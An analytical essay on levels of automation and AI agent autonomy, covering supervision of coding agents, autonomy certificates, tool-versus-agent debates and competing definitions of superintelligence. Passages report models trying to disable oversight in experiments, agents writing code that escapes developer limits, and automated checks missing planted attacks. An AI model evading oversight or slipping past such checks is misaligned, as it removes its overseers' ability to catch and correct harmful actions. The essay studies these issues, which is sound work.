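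The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments that compared automation of analysis with automation that also chose an action. Tau was 0.68 for routine performance and –0.90 for recovery. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions. Only two of the six experiments measured recovery, so the –0.90 is weak support for this general rule. An earlier experiment by Mica Endsley and David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), found that automating the execution of a task helped people while the system worked but made recovery harder after it failed.

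### The challenge from a nuclear control room

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that tasks students can learn in a few hours reveal much about work that takes years to master. They found no consistent pattern in the other four experiments. In normal conditions, airline pilots did better with more automation, military staff planning drone routes did worse, and the other two experiments found no effect. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured recovery after a breakdown, and it found no effect on recovery either.

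Jamieson and Skraaning then ran a test with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed operating procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports that awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction, and that the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

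Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who proposed the lumberjack effect, disputed this interpretation in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). They argued that the experiment did not test the effect, which predicts trouble when automated guidance disappears or gives wrong instructions. In the simulator, a valve in the plant stuck but the software guiding the crews kept working, and better guidance should help a crew deal with a stuck valve.

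They also criticised the measurements. In the awareness test, crews had to say which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it might have been too small to detect a real effect on how crews handled failures. The crews' ratings of their own experience did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

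The point about the valve is strong, and it means the nuclear study can't refute the lumberjack effect. But the original 18 experiments still had too few experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex work. The effect is reasonably well established for students doing laboratory tasks and uncertain for trained professionals. Research on ordinary drivers is also unsettled. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed, since some studies report many more glances away from the road under partial automation and others do not.

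### High automation with high human control

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, people lose control as automation increases. Shneiderman calls the scale "mind-limiting" for that reason and objects that SAE built the same unnecessary trade-off into its driving levels. He puts human control and computer automation on separate axes, so a device can be high on both.

| | Low automation | High automation |
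|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano | Camera, surgical robot |
| **Low human control** | Mousetrap, landmine | Airbag, pacemaker |

For most complex and poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman wants designers to combine extensive automation with a high degree of human control. With a surgical robot, for example, the surgeon doesn't control the blade directly but has more control over the result, because the robot allows more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach.

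The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. The manual did not mention the system, and Boeing had not trained pilots to override it. A clear warning and a practised override would have given pilots more control with the same level of automation. That difference is hard to show on a scale that treats more automation as less control.

But a device can combine high automation with high human control partly because using it involves many decisions. A photographer chooses the subject and the moment while the camera sets the focus and exposure. When a person and a computer disagree about a single decision, only one of them can prevail. An aircraft can't follow a pilot's command to pitch up and its software's command to pitch down at the same time. Some decisions must also be made too quickly for a person to approve them, such as when to inflate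 an airbag.

Shneiderman accepts that some tasks need full computer control and others full human mastery. He also warns against excessive human control and approves of devices that overrule people, such as train controls that prevent a driver from taking a curve too fast. His two axes are useful for judging a whole product, while the ten levels are better for judging a single decision within it. For example, an ignition lock that tests a driver's breath for alcohol fully controls whether the engine starts, but it does not control the steering.

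## Levels of partnership and autonomy for AI systems

Unlike an ignition lock, which takes over a single decision, an agent built on a language model can take over a whole job, such as researching a report or repairing a program. Newer scales grade how the agent and a person share that job. Morris and colleagues included one such scale in their paper on levels of AGI, separate from the grid for performance and generality. Feng and colleagues published another in 2025.

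### Roles for the AI and roles for the user

Morris and colleagues name each level after the AI's role. They include a level 0, where people work without AI, and recommend it for some teaching, for exams, and for activities people enjoy doing themselves.

| Level | How they share the work | Example | Systems likely to make it practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Tool | The person controls the task and the AI does routine parts | Grammar checker | Competent Narrow AI |
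| 2, Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when the person calls on it | Summarising documents, generating code | Expert Narrow AI, Emerging AGI |
| 3, Collaborator | They set goals and divide tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI, Competent AGI |
| 4, Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does parts of the task | Using AI to advance science | Expert AGI |
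| 5, Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | Autonomous personal assistant (not yet available) | Exceptional AGI, superintelligence |

The person plans at levels 1 and 2, the person and the AI both plan at level 3, and the AI leads at levels 4 and 5. The definitions don't specify who can interrupt, so one level 4 system might stop as soon as the person objects, while another finishes what it is doing.

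Feng and colleagues name the user's role at each level and are more specific about what the user can do. The user is whoever requested the work, which may be a person or another AI agent.

| Level | Who plans | Who acts | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, User as operator | User | User, with help from the agent on request | Controls the work throughout |
| 2, User as collaborator | Both | Both, often on separate tasks | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time |
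| 3, User as consultant | Agent, with the user's advice | Agent | Pauses the agent and asks for changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4, User as approver | Agent | Agent | Approves consequential actions and removes obstacles, such as a missing password |
| 5, User as observer | Agent | Agent | Reads the activity log and can use an emergency off switch |

Levels 3 and 4 differ partly in the questions the agent asks. A level 3 agent may ask what the user needs from a report before writing it, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

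The "consultant" is the AI in Morris and colleagues' scheme but the person in Feng and colleagues' scheme. A company rule allowing only "consultant-level" AI could therefore mean either a system that waits for the user's questions or one that works for hours and asks the user a few questions.

### One coding model at three levels

One way a programmer can use a model is for code completion, in which the model suggests the next line as the programmer types and adds it only if the programmer accepts. Feng and colleagues put code completion at level 1, while Morris and colleagues put code-generating models at level 2.

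In the afternoon the programmer asks the model why a test is failing. The model proposes one command at a time and waits for approval before running each. This fits level 2 of Feng and colleagues' scale better than level 4, "user as approver", because the programmer can edit the same files and take over. A level 4 agent asks only about obstacles and consequential actions, and Feng and colleagues describe an agent that must consult its user before every action as having low autonomy. On Morris and colleagues' scale, the model is somewhere between a collaborator and an expert.

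The programmer gives the model a list of bugs and goes home. Overnight, the model plans the repairs, runs the commands and tests the results. If it would stop for approval before deleting a database, it is at Feng and colleagues' level 4. If the programmer could only shut it down, it is at level 5. Companies already run agents overnight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes research agents at the self-driving company Nuro that have finished code changes ready for review by morning.

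The model is equally capable in all three cases, but when people check its work less often, it can make more mistakes before anyone sees them. If each command had an independent 1% chance of doing damage, a programmer who checked every command would face a 1% risk at a time. An unattended run of 300 commands would have a 95% chance of doing damage at least once.

Many real sessions don't fit a single level because the person does most of the planning and the agent does most of the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. In typical sessions, it led to about five for users who seemed to be novices at the task and 12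 for experts, so the agent's autonomy depended partly on the user's expertise.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. To get one, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent will stay at or below that level. A government agency, a nonprofit such as METR or a private company would then run its own tests. If the agent failed them, the developer would have to revise the agent or the argument.

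Other developers and agents could read an agent's certificate before working with it. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that it would be hard to steer. Certificates could also guide safety testing, which might focus on long-term planning in level 4 and 5 agents and on whether level 2 and 3 agents ask for advice at the right time.

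The weak point of Feng and colleagues' framework is its proposed test, called an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and is rated level 5 if it reaches the pass mark. If it fails, a tester gives it approvals, then advice, then more direct help, until it passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

This test largely measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. A poor agent that never asks for anything would get a low level because it fails alone and passes only when a tester steers it closely, yet in ordinary use it would run without supervision. A more direct test would record whether the agent waits in situations where it ought to stop.

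Certifiers would also have to decide how to handle products with several modes. Because a certificate sets a maximum level of autonomy, Claude Code would need one that covered its mode without permission checks, even for customers who never used that mode.

### Whether capability "unlocks" autonomy

Morris and colleagues write that greater capabilities unlock new ways of working with AI "but do not determine them". A better model makes more autonomy practical, and people then decide how much to allow. Morris and colleagues often expect a general system to need a lower grade than a narrow one for the same role, because the general system may do some tasks much better than its overall grade suggests.

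Great autonomy doesn't always require great capability. An airbag has little or no intelligence, but it can act without approval because it does one predictable thing. The claim that greater capability unlocks greater autonomy is more plausible for open-ended work, in which a system faces situations its designers did not foresee.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction between capability and permission into a procedure for the oil company ExxonMobil. It grades capability from C1, a model that returns results when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. It grades permission from A1, where a person starts every task, to A5, where the organisation sets policies and the system makes the decisions. A system's permission level can't exceed its capability level, so a C3 system can have at most A3 permission.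 Reviewers then lower the permission one level at a time until they find the risk acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

ExxonMobil runs two such systems below their ceilings:

- **C4 capability, A3 permission.** One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. A person supervises it and approves consequential repairs, because an uncontrolled repair job can corrupt data that other programs use.
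- **C3 capability, A2 permission.** The other helps engineers to interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It only gives advice, since nobody can easily undo a decision to install the wrong equipment down a well.

The first system has more permission partly because people can check its output against known data and reverse its repairs. Each of its parts is at C3, but Zheng and colleagues grade the whole system C4 because the parts can pursue a larger goal together. Their ceiling has the same problem with simple devices as the unlocking claim. Under it, an airbag would be C1 at most and would have to wait for someone to activate it.

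### Who makes the choice

These two cases show that an organisation can limit the autonomy of a capable system. But ExxonMobil decides how its own staff use its systems, whereas a company that sells an agent shares that decision with its customers.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy as the joint result of the model, the user and the product. A cautious default has limited effect if users find it annoying and can switch it off. When Claude Code still asked for approval by default, new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

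The same research supports the claim that capability does not determine autonomy. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them, though users may also have been setting harder tasks, and the product was improving.

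### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Competition may leave developers less choice than the unlocking claim suggests. The argument began with proposals to make very capable AI safer by limiting what it does. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described four forms that a superintelligent system might take:

- An **oracle** only answers questions.
- A **genie** carries out a command and then waits for the next one.
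- A **sovereign** acts on an open-ended mandate, without waiting for commands.
- A **tool** is software that does not pursue goals of its own.

A coding agent that works all night and then stops resembles a genie, though it is not superintelligent. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom thought a genie would be better if it tried to follow what its user meant rather than the exact words of the command. He also warned that people could misuse an oracle even if it worked perfectly.

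Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 for building AI systems as tools rather than agents, and later expanded the argument. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the car. He argued that if programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action to a person and keep most of the benefit.

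The writer Gwern Branwen replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. One reason is speed. If an AI system takes ten minutes to do a task and a person takes one minute to check it, removing the check saves 9% of the time. If a better system does the task in one minute, removing the same check saves half. Supervision therefore takes up a larger share of the total time as AI gets faster.

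Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to study and which experiments to run. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool at its assigned task. This does not make it as safe, since it can also do damage directly.

*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on competition. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. One of the most useful resources is the AI system itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The person can refuse, but only after noticing what the plan involves. For a related reason, Bostrom doubted that tools would be safe. A powerful search for solutions may find dangerous plans that nobody intended. He thought an explicitly agent-like structure could make a superintelligence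 more predictable.

*Aren't AIs just tools?* points out that AI companies are already building agents because their customers want them. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who use auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most approvals, submit about 25% more code changes. Some of that gap may exist because more productive programmers choose auto mode, but a manager who sees the gap has a reason to drop manual approval.

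The competitive pressure to adopt agents varies by field, and Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to them. The pressure is greatest where speed is valuable and mistakes do little harm, as in much software work. An oil company choosing equipment for a well would gain much less from saving a minute. Software work made up nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample from outside developers, and only 0.8% of all the actions in that sample appeared irreversible.

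### Whether people can supervise

Requiring a person to approve an AI system's actions reduces risk only if that person notices problems. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless. But when the agent presents a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time.

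To test how attentive people are to permission requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 people to work on a coding project and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check used in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Adding human approval to the automated check would have raised the block rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, for a total of 943 commands, because people stopped just six that the check had missed. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers protecting their own work might do better. The decline over a session is still a serious problem for any scheme that relies on hundreds of small approvals.

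In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. On Feng and colleagues' scale this raises the agent's autonomy, because the user is less involved. In the experiment, auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands, while people let through 86%. A higher autonomy level can therefore come with better checking, but auto mode still missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research planted in tests, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

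People can also supervise by watching and stepping in. Anthropic found that new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though experienced users approved fewer actions individually. This suggests experienced users had changed how they supervised, though they may also have been doing harder work. Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, most often to offer a choice between approaches.

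An agent that works overnight has nobody to interrupt it, and people seem to be less involved in the hardest tasks. For agents built by outside developers, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes mistakenly labeled them as having human involvement.

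Reviewing a plan and a few consequential actions may therefore work better than approving every command. This approach is close to Feng and colleagues' levels 3 and 4, but it depends on the agent recognising which actions are consequential. They list that recognition as an unsolved problem, along with how to stop users from approving everything automatically.

### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue that people face greater risks as they give up control. Their scale measures how much of a program's behaviour the AI model determines. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses between paths, selects functions to run and determines whether the program continues. At the top, it writes and runs new code.

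Below the top level, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around such limits in ways they did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that errors can build up over many steps and that individually safe actions can be harmful together. They accept that autonomy can make systems more helpful and efficient, but find no clear benefit in giving up control completely.

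Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. A programmer who sees a single command on a screen often has no such independent evidence to consult, which may be one reason why so many of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

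Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy in two ways. Their top level covers systems that write and run code, which includes today's coding agents even when a person approves every command. Elsewhere in the paper, they limit the term to systems that can do this "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined to an isolated test machine. The narrower definition is easier to defend, because the broader one would rule out widely used coding agents whatever their safeguards.

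*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* defines a fully autonomous system as one that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. The overnight coding agent would not qualify, because the programmer chose its goal. The paper makes 12 arguments against full autonomy, based on concerns such as models trying to disable oversight in experiments, attackers corrupting training data, and job losses. Few people would defend a lack of responsible oversight, so much of the dispute is about what oversight should involve, which the paper leaves developers and others to decide case by case.

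It also responds to the objection that people slow progress down, arguing that removing them would leave them redundant and without a sense of value. This may be true of work, but it is a poor answer to a patient whose treatment is late because someone had to check every step. The paper has a better answer to the claim that a truly autonomous agent would be ethical, which is that people have autonomy and still start wars. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the hope that AGI could help end hunger or limit climate change, and reply that people could keep some control over such a system.

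A harder objection is that human intervention can make results worse. Feng and colleagues accept that this may sometimes justify level 5, for instance when the material is too complex for the user to follow. Branwen gives the example of chess contests in which people play with computer help. The humans once improved the play, but as the programs got better, the humans increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move.

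This is a good argument against making people approve every action, but not against letting them stop the system. A chess player can leave every move to the program and still switch it off. Even Feng and colleagues' highest level of autonomy, level 5, has an off switch, so someone could accept it and still agree with Mitchell and colleagues that people should keep some control.

### Measuring self-directed behaviour

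An agent that can work alone for hours may still do nothing until someone gives it a task. In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) tries to measure whether a system starts tasks by itself, which is closer to the difference between Bostrom's genie and sovereign. The scale covers seven areas, including memory, social behaviour and forming goals. Each gets a score from 0, for a system that is inert without direct input, to 5, for one that sets and revises its own goals. Presgraves scores each area twice, once while someone is using the system and once while it is idle.

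To score 4 or more while idle, a system must pass the "Idle-Gap Test". The tester removes every prompt, schedule and outside event, then checks whether the system still does anything that comes from its own internal state. A program that sends a news summary at seven each morning fails, because a schedule triggers the summary.

| System | Average score in use | Average score while idle |
|---|---|---|
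| Airi | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Only Airi, a companion program, passed the test. Presgraves built Airi and scored all six systems, using about 11 months of direct interaction for Airi and mostly public documentation for the others. The averages also treat the steps between levels as equal. The table is therefore weak evidence about how the systems compare, though it shows that an agent can be quite independent during a task and almost inactive between tasks.

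The test is also ambiguous. Presgraves does not count a repeating timer as a trigger if it only gives the system computing time and nobody could predict from the timer what the system will do. But a user could schedule Claude Code to run every hour and do whatever seems useful, and its actions might be just as hard to predict. Independent raters could make the comparison fairer by giving every system the same timer and open-ended instruction, then recording what each one does.

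## What counts as superintelligence

Superintelligence is a grade of ability, so a system could reach it with very little autonomy. Bostrom's oracle, for example, would be superintelligent even though it only answers questions. Writers disagree about whom such a system must outperform, at how many tasks, and by how much.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good treated this capacity for self-improvement as a consequence of the definition, whereas El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, make it part of the definition and use it to separate "ultraintelligence"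 from superintelligence.

That consequence is less certain now than it seemed in 1965. Good compared the machine with one person, but building a leading AI model takes a large organisation. A machine could surpass each member of that organisation at everything and still be worse at designing AI than all of them working together.

Nick Bostrom's early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. "Practically every" is a little weaker than Good's "all", since it allows a few gaps. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom later distinguished three forms:

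- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that achieve far more together than any one of them could.
- **Quality superintelligence** thinks better than people do, and can reach conclusions that they could not.

Morris and colleagues reserve the label "artificial superintelligence" for a general system that outperforms everyone. Unlike Good and Bostrom, they set no minimum margin, so narrowly outperforming the best person is enough. They add that such a system might have skills no person has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

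*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher standard. It defines AGI as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all of them. It gives the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI must reliably do better than this group in about a tenth of the time or less.

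| Definition | Whom the system must outperform | Range | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | The cleverest person | All intellectual activities | Far better |
| Bostrom | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much smarter |
| Morris and colleagues | Everyone, as individuals | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | Any |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks people care about | Reliably better, and about ten times faster |

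Limiting the experts to the technology of 2010 keeps the standard from rising as people's tools improve. Without that limit, the experts could pass any test by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one.

Their group can also rely on its best member. This matters for tasks such as chess, where 20,000 strong players voting on each move might well lose to the world champion. On such tasks the system only has to beat the best individual, as in Morris and colleagues' definition.

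The speed requirement is harder to defend. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that some experiments run in real time and that nobody can simulate them well enough to replace them. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, whoever designs it. Either "virtually all tasks" excludes much of medicine and biology, or no system could qualify.

Running the full comparison would also take more resources than anyone has. The closest substitute is the record of problems that a whole field has worked on for many years. The gap between AGI and ASI is also wide. A system that matched human experts across a broad range of fields without surpassing them would fall between the two, although Genewein and colleagues accept that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence.

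### The Legg-Hutter measure

All four definitions compare a system with people. Legg and Hutter tried to do without people in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game, a puzzle or a simulated office. The reward tells the agent how well it is doing, so each environment contains its own goal. The score of an agent π is

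Υ(π) = Σ 2^(–K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every computable environment μ, meaning every one that a computer program could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string has high complexity, because a program can do little better than spell it out.

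Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, which is 1/1,024 at K = 10 and about one in a million at K = 20. An agent that earns 1% of the reward in the simpler environment therefore gains about ten times as many points as an agent that earns the full reward in the more complex one.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, though the formula 2k⁴ – 20k³ + 70k² – 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and the weighting likewise gives higher scores to agents that, on average, expect simple patterns.

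*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. Another problem is that K depends on the programming language used to write the shortest program. Changing the language can alter K only by a limited amount, which Legg and Hutter expected to be small for any reasonable choice. But a change that makes one environment's program ten bits longer reduces that environment's weight by more than 99.9%. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of language may matter in practice.

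Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To find K, one would have to check that no shorter program describes the environment. Some of the shorter programs run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which of them will ever finish. Finding a program that describes the environment shows only that K is no larger than that program's length. The true score can still be approximated ever more closely, so Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a usable substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Any real test can use only a finite sample of environments.

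### AIXI and the continuum

The formula also has a highest possible score, which belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI. The measure grew out of Hutter's earlier work defining AIXI. The agent starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its world, and gives simpler ones higher probability. It updates those probabilities after each observation, then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

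No agent can beat AIXI's weighted average performance over all environments, but a less intelligent agent could beat it in a particular one. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who answers "yes" gets the note, except at the thirteenth, when the man shoots anyone who says "yes". An intelligent player will have learned to answer "yes" by then, while a player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive.

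No computer can run AIXI, because it depends on K. Programs can approximate it, and the approximations improve with more computing power, but the simplest ones need rapidly growing amounts of power for small gains. AIXI therefore shows that the scale has a top, but not how to reach it. AIXI learns everything from scratch, so Genewein and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is with a method for building and training models, not with a finished model such as Claude Fable 5.2.

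Genewein and colleagues use the measure mainly to argue that intelligence is a continuum. Scores run from agents that act at random up to AIXI, with no gap between AGI and ASI. They conclude that the exact thresholds matter little, as long as an ASI would score much higher than an AGI. Two researchers could then agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it has become superintelligent.

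Levels can be useful even on a continuum, as 0°C is on the temperature scale because water freezes there. A level of AI is similarly useful if something people care about changes there, for example if a company can stop hiring experts to check the results. The Legg-Hutter score does not identify any such point. Nobody knows what score 20,000 experts would get, so nobody can place Genewein and colleagues' own standard on the continuum. A real system's overall score may also rise smoothly while its abilities, compared with people's, rise unevenly.

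### Three test cases

A chess program, a million copies of an average worker, and a brilliant but unreliable mathematician are all superhuman in some way. The table shows how each definition of superintelligence classifies them.

| Definition | Chess program | A million copies of a median-level worker | System that proves famous theorems but fails office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | No, if some individual is still better at anything | No |
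| Bostrom, collective form | No | Possibly | No |
| Bostrom, domain-specific | Yes, in chess | No | Yes, in mathematics |
| Morris and colleagues | No, superhuman but narrow | No for one copy, unclear for the group | No, unless most of the test is mathematics |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | Only if the group beats groups of experts | No |
| Legg-Hutter measure | Very low score | Unknown | Unknown |

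Legg and Hutter rank the chess program Deep Blue below a simple program that remembers which action has brought the most reward after each observation. The simple program would lose every game of chess, but it would learn elementary patterns in countless environments where Deep Blue could do nothing.

Whether the copies count as superintelligent depends partly on whether the "system" is one worker or the whole group. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances. According to *Collective superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry by Leo and Pablo, Bostrom requires the collective form to vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. That test is demanding if large companies count as cognitive systems. Walmart has about two million employees, and few people would call it superintelligent. A million copies that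 never slept would each work about four times as many hours a week as a full-time employee. Together they would provide the labour of about four million people, though each copy would still have median ability.

More workers help most when the work divides easily, as in reading a million contracts. They can also help with a single hard problem. If each of a million copies had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of solving it, the chance that at least one would succeed would be over 99.99%. But identical copies tend to share blind spots, and extra attempts don't help if every copy fails for the same reason. The group must also recognise the right answer when one member finds it, which is easier for a formal proof that a computer can check than for a business strategy, which has no comparable test.

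Unlike human employees, AI copies can load the memory of a copy that has learned a speciality, so a group of average learners might become a group of experts. Genewein and colleagues treat the benefits of such groups as an open question, because larger groups may be harder to coordinate. A million copies could therefore meet their definition of superintelligence if they learned and cooperated well, but the number alone would not be enough.

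The theorem prover resembles the AI systems of late 2026. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), came with a machine-checked proof. Specialists had not refuted the hypothesis in more than 20 years, although many believed it and so had little reason to try. Genewein and colleagues also list a machine-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers. Yet Epoch AI found that leading models fell short of the standard it expects of its staff.

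The definitions of Good, Bostrom, and Genewein and colleagues would all exclude a system that excelled at algebraic topology but failed at ordinary office work, because that gap is far too large for general superintelligence. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks to be tested, so the result under their framework depends on which ones are chosen. If office tasks made up 10% of a test and the pass mark were 90%, a system that outperformed everyone at everything else would qualify. The system's Legg-Hutter score might be high or low, because algebraic topology and filing expenses both carry little weight compared with the simplest environments.

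### When people add nothing

Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system would be an ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as it did together with a large group of people. A system can far outperform the group without meeting this definition. Suppose the group scores 40 on some broad test, the system scores 90, and the group and system working together score 95. The people still add five points, so the system has not made them obsolete.

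They reject this definition for two reasons. It sets a higher and less certain standard, because people working with a very capable AI might keep improving its results long after it had surpassed them. It also encourages a misreading of "obsolete", because even if people could add nothing to the system's thinking, somebody would still have to use it to produce things people find worthwhile.

A high standard is not necessarily a flaw, and their own is high too. The point about usefulness is stronger, because many tasks depend on what people want. An architect's client, for example, knows things about the family's habits that no system could deduce from the plot of land, however intelligent it was. If that knowledge counts as a contribution, people will always add something and no system can qualify. If it counts as part of the instructions, the test has to separate giving instructions from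 helping, which is difficult when the client changes the plans after seeing a draft.

People may also fail to improve a system's results for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. They can't improve a pocket calculator's multiplication, so the test has to cover a wide range of tasks. They might also be unable to help a system with a confusing display because they can't understand what it is doing. A better display could let them help, and the system would then lose its superintelligence grade without becoming less able.

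Still, the comparison would be useful to an organisation deciding whether to keep people in a particular job. The organisation would only need to test the system with and without its current staff, not against imaginary experts from 2010. The test would show whether people improve the results of that job, which is a narrower question than whether the system is superintelligent.

### A scale with numerical conditions

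Przemyslaw Chojecki tried to make the top level testable in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they can use. Chojecki's levels run from AAI-0 (fixed automation) through AAI-4 (full AGI) to AAI-5 (superintelligence). They draw on a weighted geometric mean of scores from 0 to 1 for ten properties, including planning, memory, coordination and work done per dollar.

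To reach AAI-5, a system must meet six conditions on the same set of tests:

- It outperforms teams of experts, or the best existing AI, by a statistically clear margin in every family of tasks. (The paper also gives a looser figure of 95% of families.)
- Its rate of self-improvement is steady or rising in at least 80% of families, and does not fall sharply in the rest.
- It scores at least 0.9 for coordination and for the accuracy of its stated probabilities. Robots need the same score for physical action.
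- It scores at least 0.9 for work done per dollar.
- It keeps finding useful new tools and improving itself, and each gain disappears when testers remove the change that caused it.
- Its combined score is two fixed steps above its score at AAI-4.

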